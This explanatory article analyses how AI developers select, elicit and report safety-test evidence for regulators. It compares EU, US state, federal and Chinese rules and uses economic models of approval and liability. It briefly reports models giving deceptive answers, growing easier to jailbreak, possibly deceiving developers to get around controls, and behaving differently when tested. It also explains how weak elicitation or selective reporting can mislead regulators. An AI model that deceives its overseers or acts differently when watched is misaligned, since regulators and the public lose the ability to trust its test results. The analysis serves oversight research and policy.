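# How AI developers choose the safety evidence they show to regulators

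## What does a developer decide when it gathers its own safety evidence?

Developers of advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities and bad conduct. These safety evaluations check whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or deceive the people supervising it. The developer usually runs most of the tests itself and reports the results in a system card, a document published with the model. Governments increasingly want to see such results, and some want a say in whether the model is released. The regulator then has to judge a product largely on evidence that the seller produced. Drug regulators have done this for decades, and most economic and statistical models of the problem deal with drugs.

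### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit the most advanced AI models. They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a firm test its product before taking some further step, such as release, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. A regulator that doesn't require testing is only a gatekeeper, like an office that issues business licences. If the regulator can't refuse permission, the developer has to give the public or the government some information but may release the model whatever the results were.

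Several AI laws and orders give the regulator no veto. Carpenter and Ezell cite a 2023 US executive order that required developers of certain models to report test results. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines the implementation of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which is also a disclosure law, as its name suggests. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, made the same distinction in June 2026 when he argued for going beyond transparency to compulsory testing and auditing, with power to block or reverse a release. The US government's current approach is harder to classify. It seeks access to models for up to thirty days before release, under a framework it has not published, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

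The veto raises the stakes of every result, because a bad score may block the whole release, when a developer that only has to publish its results may lose just customers or reputation. Carpenter and Ezell see a benefit in this. The regulator probably sets a higher bar than the developer would set for itself, so the developer tests more and keeps closer to the methods the regulator prescribes. But the veto also gives the developer a strong interest in which results the regulator sees.

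A drug company must register a molecule before testing it on people, and the FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that an AI regulator would see as much. It might know the developer but see only some of its tests, or examine the original model but not the modified one. It might also see every test and still miss a danger that none of them could detect.

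### The developer's five choices

After finishing a model, a developer decides whether to test for a given risk, which evaluation to use, which version of the model to test, how hard to try to draw out its abilities, when to stop testing, and what to report and how to word it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests that covers many of these decisions. A developer following it would state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, and what result would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out.

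A developer decides whether to test at all, and this is the hardest choice for outsiders to observe. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found no safety evaluation in the model card of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. A reader of that card cannot tell whether DeepSeek ran no tests or ran some and did not publish the results.

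A developer also chooses which evaluations to rely on. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it could no longer use its usual tests to rule out a high level of ability at autonomous AI research. It went ahead based on a survey of its own employees, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) in his system card review *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The employees may well have been right, but they are hardly neutral. Small changes to a test also matter. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in the published benchmark ProtocolQA into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may be an improvement, but it also tends to lower scores. Readers need to know about it because a low score on a test of dangerous ability suggests that the model poses less risk.

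The developer must also choose which version of the model to test. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. Testing with these safeguards on measures roughly what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while testing with them off measures what an attacker could get after bypassing them or stealing the model. Bowen and colleagues report that Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded version. At the time, customers could fine-tune the model (train it further) on any data they chose, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

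Besides choosing which version to test, a developer decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, extra tools or more attempts. Too little elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.6 was "under-elicited" in one sabotage-related test, enough to weaken Anthropic's own confidence in the result.

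A developer decides when to stop testing and release the model, often with questions still open. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 on traffic resembling real use flagged some kinds of deceptive answer less often and others, such as pretending to be human, more often. OpenAI thought false positives might explain the pattern and planned to investigate, but it released the model first. Mowshowitz objects in *GPT 5.5* (2026) that a developer with no time to investigate a flaw in its evaluation has to assume the worst until it does.

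Last, the developer decides what to report. It may report nothing for a while. In early April 2025 Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was on its way, but a week later it had still published no model card. The developer also has discretion over wording. In the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google wrote that the results of its red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, "satisfied required launch thresholds". Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), complains that Google's 217-page safety report changes which measures and older models it uses so that Argon wins every comparison. Developers do publish bad news. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak, meaning to talk out of their safeguards, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), credits it for saying so plainly.

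### A worked example

A small numerical example can show how much these choices are worth. Suppose a model is either acceptably safe or unsafe, and before any testing the developer and the regulator both put the probability that it is safe, called the prior, at 0.6.

The regulator can make two mistakes. A false approval releases an unsafe model, and a false rejection keeps back a safe one. Let the regulator gain 1 unit from approving a safe model, lose 4 from approving an unsafe one, and get nothing from a refusal, so that a false rejection costs it the 1 unit it could have had. If the probability of safety is *q*, approval is worth

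*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × 4

to the regulator, and this is positive only when *q* is above 0.8. That figure is the regulator's approval standard, the lowest probability of safety at which it prefers release. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, an economic model of drug approval, derive the cutoff for an immediate decision in the same way, from the point where expected gain and expected loss cancel out. Only the ratio of loss to gain matters. A regulator that minded a false approval just as much as it valued a correct one would have a standard of 0.5, and one that minded it nine times as much would have a standard of 0.9.

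At the prior of 0.6, approval is worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the regulator refuses. The developer needs evidence. Suppose there is a test that 90% of safe models pass, and that 30% of unsafe models pass as well. Out of 100 models like this one, the results would on average be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Unsafe | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Of the 66 models that pass, 54 are safe, so a pass raises the probability of safety from 0.6 to 54/66, or about 0.82. Of the 34 that fail, 6 are safe, so a fail lowers it to about 0.18. Bayes' theorem gives these updated probabilities, which are called posteriors. The posterior after a pass is just above the standard of 0.8, and the posterior after a fail is far below it.

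If the regulator approves every model that passes, it makes 12 false approvals and 6 false rejections per 100 models. Its net gain is 54 − 4 × 12 = 6 units, compared with 60 for a regulator that made no mistakes. The test therefore benefits the regulator only slightly. It benefits the developer much more, because it raises the chance of approval from zero to 66%.

The two posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, average 0.6 again. The average equals the regulator's prior belief for any test whose result the regulator always sees and correctly interprets. Such a test can raise or lower the regulator's belief in a particular case, but it cannot raise it on average. A developer that wants to raise the average has to interfere with what the regulator sees or understands, and the choices listed above let it do so.

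If the developer makes only a half-hearted effort at elicitation, so that 60% of unsafe models pass instead of 30%, the probability that a passing model is safe falls to 54/78, or about 0.69, which is below the standard. A regulator that does not know about the weak elicitation still calculates 0.82 and approves the model. Per 100 models, it makes 24 false approvals instead of 12, and its gain of 6 units becomes a loss of 42.

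Or take reporting. Suppose that the developer runs a second test with the same error rates, independent of the first, and that the model passes one and fails the other. Together the two results put the probability of safety at about 0.39. If the developer shows only the pass, and the regulator has no idea that there was another test, the regulator arrives at 0.82 once more. (A developer that keeps repeating tests and reports the best result is doing this on a larger scale.)

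All these figures are invented, and nobody has good ones for real AI models. "Acceptably safe" is a matter of degree and depends on use. The 90% and the 30% are a bigger problem. Drug regulators can estimate such rates because they have large samples and known harms to look for, such as liver damage. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of anything similar for catastrophic AI risks one of the greatest obstacles to approval regulation of AI. A real regulator would therefore be unsure how strongly a pass indicates safety, even if the developer had left nothing out.

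### Selection without falsehood

In the example with two tests, the developer did not lie, because the model did pass the test that the regulator saw. Economists call such results verifiable evidence, meaning that the developer can withhold them but cannot forge them. Reporting some results and withholding others is selective disclosure. In falsification, the developer changes the result or rigs the test so that the result no longer means what it appears to mean.

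McCaslin and colleagues mention two scandals that illustrate the difference between falsifying evidence and selecting it. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data and testing of its diesel cars, which is falsification. The drug company Merck, by their account, purposely obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. That is much closer to selection, and it still exposed many patients to serious heart risks. A penalty for false statements would deter falsification but might not deter selection.

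Henry and Ottaviani assume throughout that evidence is verifiable. In their basic model, everyone sees the results as they arrive. They add that the outcome would be the same if the developer saw the results privately and could disclose them in verifiable form, but only if the regulator could observe how long the research had lasted. That condition roughly holds for drugs, whose trials are registered, but it is doubtful for AI, because a developer can run an evaluation on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. The assumption that developers cannot forge results is also weaker for AI than for drugs. McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders may be unable to reproduce results even from a very detailed report, since the developer may have used private versions of the model or the test. For now, treating AI results as verifiable mostly means assuming that developers will not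 risk being caught in an outright lie.

A developer can have gaps in its safety evidence without having anything to hide, because tests take money and time. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) models a drug company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and must decide whether a trial is worth paying for, and the company may reasonably decide that it isn't. McCaslin and colleagues describe evaluation teams under intense pressure from commercial schedules. But a developer that expects a bad result also has a reason to judge a test too expensive or too slow, and to outsiders the two cases look alike.

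Security is another good reason to withhold details, because a full account of a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon. It is a stronger reason to withhold them from the public than from a regulator. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Bowen and colleagues likewise want developers to share detailed methods and results with government bodies when they cannot publish them.

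## Which governments require safety evidence, and who chooses it?

Where a developer offers a model determines what it must show a government about its tests. As of December 2026, the European Union, California and China have binding rules in force. New York's law and the first parts of an Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government tests some models before release, but only by agreement with the developer.

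The table compares the six. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a unit of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models.

| Rules | Who picks the tests? | Who runs them? | Must the developer report bad results? | Can the government refuse release? | Penalty for omission or false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developer, using state-of-the-art methods | Developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the code of practice | Yes, to the regulator | Not in advance, but it can restrict or recall a model later | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
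| California | Developer | Developer | In summary, for assessments under its own framework | No | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York (from January 2027) | Developer | Developer | As in California | No, though a large developer must register | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois (in stages, 2027 and 2028) | Developer | Developer; an outside auditor checks compliance | As in California | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
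| US federal agreements | CAISI, for its own tests | CAISI | No general duty | No | None specific to the agreements |
| China | The state sets the risks and pass rates; the developer writes the questions | Developer or a firm it hires | Results on all listed risks, which must reach the pass rates | Yes | Warning, correction order or suspension; fines under other laws |

Only China's regulator can block a product's release until it has seen test results, and those results mostly concern the content of a chatbot's answers.

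### Recall without a veto in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has this risk. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and record the results in technical documentation. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can demand the documentation. The Act does not list which tests to run, so the developer chooses them.

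In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that fills in much of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market, or shortly afterwards if it sends an interim version. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, describes its evaluations and their results, and includes a few randomly chosen samples of the model's outputs from those evaluations.

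The samples are useful because a regulator who reads the raw outputs might notice that the testers barely tried. A pass rate alone doesn't show whether elicitation was serious or half-hearted, and in the worked example that difference turned a gain of 6 units into a loss of 42. Under the code, developers should also match the effort a realistic attacker would make to draw out the model's abilities.

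Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. The developer searches for and hires the evaluators, which may affect how independent they are.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect, misleading or incomplete information. Including incomplete information matters because a developer that reports a passed test but withholds a failed one has said nothing incorrect. But the Commission has to make a request first, and it needs some idea of what is missing to request the right information.

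A developer that has delivered its model report can release the model without waiting for an answer, so the EU doesn't have approval regulation for these models in the strict sense. Its powers are closer to those the US government had under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. As Carpenter and Ezell recount, that law let officials inspect drugs and remove them after sale, and officials could veto drugs before sale only from the 1930s.

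### Three American state laws

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities and what it does about them. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under that framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

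The developer therefore chooses what goes into both the framework and the summary of the assessments the framework requires. Suppose its framework names three biological tests and its staff run ten. On the plain wording of the statute, it has to summarise only the three. It may leave out the other seven unless the omission makes a published statement about catastrophic risk materially misleading, which the statute forbids. Omitting a failed test might well do that. But only the attorney general can bring a case, and would first need to find out that the test existed. The developer could also argue in its defence that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

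Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. For test results, the statute relies much more on trust than on verification, since it gives no state official access to a model or power to order a test. Its whistleblower protection is probably its best means of uncovering hidden results. Developers may not punish employees who work on assessing these risks if they report a violation to the authorities. An earlier draft also protected contractors, but legislators removed them, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so testers hired on contract are presumably not protected.

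Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the model does this during an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exemption is reasonable because a duty to report every such result would discourage developers from running the test. But it also means the state learns of the result only if the developer includes it in a summary.

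Developers also send the office a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from the documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

The penalties are small. A violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and far less for the leading developers. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. Another analysis, in the California Legislature's record, shows that amendments removed a requirement for independent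 audits starting in 2030.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million. The amended law, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's reporting duties almost word for word, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

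New York adds what looks like a licence. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people, but no test results. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, this makes the state a gatekeeper, though a mild one, since the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The new office that administers the law may matter more than the registration, because it can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could conceivably use that power to ask for a list of every safety evaluation a developer ran.

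Illinois adopted the same basic scheme in July 2026 and kept the audit requirement that its two predecessors had dropped. The state House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the developer may not make payment depend on the findings, and the auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents.

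*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audit as a check that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can report that a developer skipped an evaluation its framework required, or left the result out of its summary, which would make results harder to hide. But Latham & Watkins' account describes no requirement for the auditor to test a model or judge whether the framework is any good. The developer also redacts the audit report before the state receives it. And because all three states penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, a developer that promises few tests runs less legal risk than one that promises many.

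### Testing by agreement

One advantage of the federal arrangement over the state laws is that the government runs its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to have their models reviewed before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Developers can decide whether to take part, but they can't choose the questions in a test that CAISI designs.

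President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 built on these agreements without making them compulsory. It encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access, mainly to find and repair software vulnerabilities, and expressly disclaims any licensing regime (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The order gives the government no power to refuse a release, so if Conner is right that the result works as licensing in practice, it does so through pressure on developers.

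Voluntary access also creates a selection problem. A developer that expects a good result loses little by giving CAISI access, while one with a worrying model can offer less time or a weaker version, or decline to take part. If every developer normally took part, the government could treat a refusal as a bad sign. But a refusal is weaker evidence when it might equally reflect a tight release schedule or a fear of leaks.

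### China's filing procedure

China's interim measures, in force since August 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the public. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company can't launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing.

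China's current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025 and is far more specific than anything in Europe or the United States. It lists 31 risks. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, test its model on a sample of at least 1,000, and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. It must also use separate question banks to show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

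The state sets the subjects the test must cover and the pass mark. The company writes the questions, runs the test or pays another firm to run it, and reports the score. A company can't skip an awkward risk, but it can write easy questions about it. If it misses the pass mark, it can adjust its filters and try again before filing. Officials can also question the model themselves, which limits how easy a company can make its questions.

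This comes closest to approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, in which testing is compulsory and the regulator receives the results and can refuse approval. But the listed risks are chiefly political content, discrimination, commercial wrongs and violations of personal rights. A pass is therefore little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

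Most other governments have less capacity to evaluate safety evidence. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed the readiness of 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. They found that most countries had fairly well-developed institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying compliance. Such a country can require developers to submit test results, but it will struggle to judge them.

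### Proposals for a stronger regulator

The White House briefly considered regulating AI models like drugs. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an order under which companies would release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). Other officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but not the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

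The officials who wanted only access prevailed. The administration's draft later in May was already voluntary, and both the draft and the final order rule out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump still dropped a planned signing in May because he feared the order would weaken American companies against Chinese competitors, and the version he signed in June cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

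In October 2026 Anthropic took a draft bill to members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators routine access. The government could block a release if it determined that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. In *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, The Business Times attributes these details to Politico's reporting and a company spokesperson.

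This would be a real veto, but the burden of proof would differ from the FDA's. A drug company must persuade the regulator that its product is acceptable, and the regulator refuses if the evidence is thin. In the worked example, the regulator with a standard of 0.8 refused a model whose probability of safety was 0.6. Under Anthropic's proposal, as reported, the government would have to establish an imminent danger, so thin evidence would favour release. A developer would mostly need to avoid bad results, rather than produce good ones as a drug company must, and the easiest way to do that is to test less or less rigorously. The bill's compulsory testing and outside evaluators would work against that incentive, though their effect would depend heavily on how tightly Congress specified them.

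A proposal in Australia would make independent evaluation mandatory, so someone other than the developer would run at least some of the tests. This would amount to approval regulation only if an official could refuse release because of the results.

### Why the drug model fits AI poorly

Political reluctance is one reason so few regulators have a veto. Carpenter and Ezell give other reasons, which would remain even if a legislature wanted an FDA for AI. They argue that drug approval works because of conditions that took most of a century to develop, and that several of these are missing for AI.

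Developers and their customers constantly modify AI models by fine-tuning them, connecting them to tools, and building them into larger systems, and any of these changes can alter the risk. A regulator then has to decide when a modified model counts as a new product and how far old test results still apply to it. Drug regulators avoid this problem because pharmacies sell the same molecule that was tested in trials, so the experience of thousands of patients is evidence about one product. The company that deploys an AI model may also not be the one that built it, and may lack the information to test it properly. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and lets each large developer explain in its framework how it decides what qualifies. The developer therefore helps decide what counts as a new product, as well as which tests to use.

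It is also less clear when to require approval for an AI model than for a drug. A drug that fails its trials harms nobody if it is never used, but an unreleased model can do harm if someone steals it or its developer uses it internally, so a veto at release may come too late. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for example before a large training run. The American state laws require large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and send officials periodic summaries of its risks, but they don't require approval for that use.

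Drug trials are also hard to hide, because they involve hospitals, patients, funding agencies and outside statisticians. An AI developer can run an evaluation without any of these, and may not even document it. Supervising such a company closely would take a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and regulators saw hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter.

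Even in medicine, companies can be slow to finish testing a drug once the regulator has approved it and given up its veto. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up trials that companies had promised for new drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments. They were this slow even though the regulator knew exactly which trials they had promised, so a rule that relies on AI developers to finish their testing after release deserves some suspicion.

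A government can know that a large model exists without knowing which tests its developer ran. Development is easier to observe than testing because training takes enormous computing power, which data-centre operators can detect. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the expense may also keep the number of developers manageable. The present laws rely on much the same idea when they set thresholds for computing power and revenue.

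The hardest condition to meet concerns the possible harms, which are far less well known for AI than for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two degrees of ignorance. A regulator may be able to list the possible harms but not assign probabilities to them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, or it may be unable to list them all. In either case, an approval standard expressed as a probability is hard to apply. For example, a regulator that wants to be 80% sure a model is safe cannot apply that threshold if nobody can tell whether the current evidence supports 50% or 95% confidence.

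Red teaming doesn't solve this problem, because testers mostly look for dangers they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI also poses a difficulty that drugs don't, because training may produce a model that behaves well in tests but differently in use.

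Writing in 2024, Carpenter and Ezell also left open the possibility of approval regulation. They argued that governments might learn their way towards it through lighter rules, as drug regulators did, and the state laws and the European code can be read as experiments of that kind. Illinois's auditors and the AI Office's power to run its own tests would both make hidden testing somewhat easier to detect, but neither does much about unknown harms. Carpenter and Ezell also conceded that the gradual approach has a serious weakness, because drug law advanced partly through crises and the worst harms from AI may be hard to recover from.

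## Why do developers and regulators want different evidence?

A developer and a regulator can agree on how likely a model is to be safe and still disagree about releasing it, because they stand to gain and lose different things. In the worked example, the regulator's payoffs gave it an approval standard of 0.8, but the developer's payoffs look quite different.

### Two sets of payoffs

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, an economic comparison of ways to regulate risky products, assume that an unregulated company earns the same from a product whether it turns out good or bad. Let the developer earn 1 unit from release in either case, and let *L* be its liability, the damages or fines it pays if the model is unsafe. If the probability of safety is *q*, release is worth

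*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *L*) = 1 − (1 − *q*) × *L*

to the developer. This is positive when *q* is above 1 − 1/*L*. If *L* is below 1, release pays however dangerous the model is, so the developer's standard is 0.

| | Safe model released | Unsafe model released | Approval standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, no liability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Developer, liability of 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Developer, liability of 4 | 1 | −3 | 0.75 |
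| Regulator | 1 | −4 | 0.8 |
| Developer and regulator combined | 2 | −3 | 0.6 |

The regulator's row covers only what the public gains or suffers. The regulator doesn't pay for the tests, and it loses no revenue when it refuses approval. Henry and Ottaviani measure welfare by adding the two parties' payoffs. The developer's liability payments cancel out of that sum because somebody receives them. By this measure, the regulator in the example is too strict, because the combined standard is only 0.6.

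### What a test is worth to each side

A test is worth nothing to someone who would do the same thing whatever the result. A developer that has a standard of 0 and needs nobody's permission is in this position, so a safety evaluation only uses up its resources. If the regulator has a veto, the test in the worked example is worth 0.66 units per model to the developer but only 0.06 to the regulator.

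Suppose the regulator now requires models that pass the first test to pass a second, independent test with the same error rates. False approvals fall from 12 to about 4 per 100 models, and the regulator's net gain rises from 6 units to about 34. The developer's chance of approval falls from 66% to 52%, so the developer would rather stop after the first pass. Formal models of when a developer stops testing start from this conflict.

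When the regulator already leans towards approval, the developer doesn't want even the first test. If the prior is 0.9 instead of 0.6, the regulator would approve the model untested. A test then gives the developer a 16% chance of a failure that blocks the release, and no chance of improving its position. The regulator values the test at 0.19 units, three times as much as before. So a developer seeks out tests when it couldn't release the model without them, and avoids them when it could. European and American rules let a developer release a model without waiting for a decision, so it can usually release without the tests.

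The regulator's demand for tests is also distorted, because the developer pays for them. A regulator that cares only about its own errors will ask for any test that improves its decisions, even one that costs far more than the improvement is worth. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the experiments before a decision are the main cost of approval regulation, and the decision itself costs little by comparison.

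### What liability changes

With a liability of 2, the developer's standard rises from 0 to 0.5. If there were no veto, the developer would expect 0.2 units from releasing the model untested at the prior of 0.6. If it tested first and released only after a pass, it would expect 0.42 units, because out of every 100 models, it would gain 1 unit on each of the 54 safe ones that pass and lose 1 on each of the 12 unsafe ones that pass. The test is worth 0.22 units to the developer even if no regulator asks for it.

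Liability also reduces the temptation to game the veto. In the earlier example, half-hearted elicitation led to 12 extra approvals per 100 models, all unsafe. A developer without liability gains 12 units from these approvals, while a developer with a liability of 2 loses 12. The liable developer also doesn't want to hide the failure when a model passes one test and fails another, because the true probability that the model is safe, 0.39, is below the developer's own standard.

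The developer and the regulator still disagree about any model whose probability of being safe is between 0.5 and 0.8. This includes an untested model at 0.6 and a model at about 0.66 that has passed two tests and failed a third. If the developer shows only the two passes, the regulator estimates the second model's probability of safety at 0.93 and approves it. The release is worth 0.32 units to the developer and is a loss of 0.7 units for the public. In theory, a liability of 5 units would eliminate the disagreement.

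But liability also makes approval less valuable, which makes the testing that leads to approval less valuable too. With the veto back in place, the test is worth 0.66 units to a developer without liability and 0.42 to one with a liability of 2. If the test costs 0.5 units, only the developer without liability will run it. Yet the test is worth running, because it produces a combined gain of 0.72 units before its cost.

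Henry and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. Making a company pay for all the damage it causes gives it the right incentives only if a good product benefits nobody but the company. If the benefits to others are small, they recommend using liability to discourage excessive testing of doubtful products. If the benefits are large, they recommend protecting approved products from liability and setting a lenient approval standard. They consider the benefits to others large for drugs, small for most ordinary products and intermediate for aircraft.

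AI models are probably similar to drugs, since they are worth much more to many users than they cost. But Henry and colleagues also assume that someone can withdraw a product after enough bad news. Nobody can withdraw a model that has been stolen or that its developer has released for anyone to download, so the argument for lenience is weaker for AI.

### Why developers test too little for harm to others

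Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to everyone at once or first beta test it on a limited number of users. The test may reveal how harmful the algorithm is, and the developer then decides whether to release it widely or withdraw it. Each user imposes a small harm on the whole population, for example by adding to fraud or political polarisation.

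Let *b* be a user's gain from the algorithm, minus any harm to that user, and let *h* be the expected harm that one more user causes each person. In a population of *N*, the developer skips the test if *b* is at least χ*h*, where χ is its own exposure to the harm. A planner who counted everyone would skip it only if *b* were at least (*N* + χ)*h*. If the developer suffers as much as any other person, χ is 1, and in a country of a million people the developer accepts about a million times as much expected harm as the planner would before testing. If χ is 0, the developer never tests for harm to others.

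At moderate levels of risk, the developer releases the algorithm untested when it ought to test. At high levels it does test, but on too many people, because it undercounts the harm the test does. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, which has a similar effect. Testing on too many people is less of a concern for laboratory evaluations, since they don't expose the public, but the problem of releasing without testing applies to them directly.

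Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example.

Making developers liable for all the harm their models cause would solve the problem if developers and the regulator had the same beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects to pay less. In the running example, a liability of 5 makes the developer require the same 0.8 probability of safety as the regulator before release. A developer that thinks its model is 90% likely to be safe will still want to release it when the regulator thinks the probability is 60%. Limited liability makes this worse, because a company ignores any damage beyond what it could pay. Developers also can't count on insurance,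 since major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

The regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance, but to set the correct tax it would have to know what the developer believes. The correct tax is higher for optimistic developers, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

Approval regulation avoids this difficulty because the regulator can act on its own beliefs. The regulator limits the number of users in the test, looks at the results, and then allows or forbids wide release. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that, in their 2026 model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome for society.

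Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) were less optimistic in an earlier version of their paper, revised in September 2024, in which testing and approval did not restore the social optimum. In that version, the developer also chose how far its algorithm would go beyond existing technology. Under fairly general conditions it went too far, because it bore so little of the harm that would remain after approval. The regulator could threaten to ban any algorithm that went further than the ideal one. But once such an algorithm exists and tests well, approving it does more good than banning it, so the developer has no reason to believe the threat.

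The 2026 version drops this choice and starts with an algorithm that already exists. The older result seems more relevant to AI companies, which decide what to train long before they ask for permission to release it. Approval can correct the decision to release a model but still leave developers building models that are too risky. Liability may help. In an even earlier revision, from January 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues found that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the optimum when tests were cheap.

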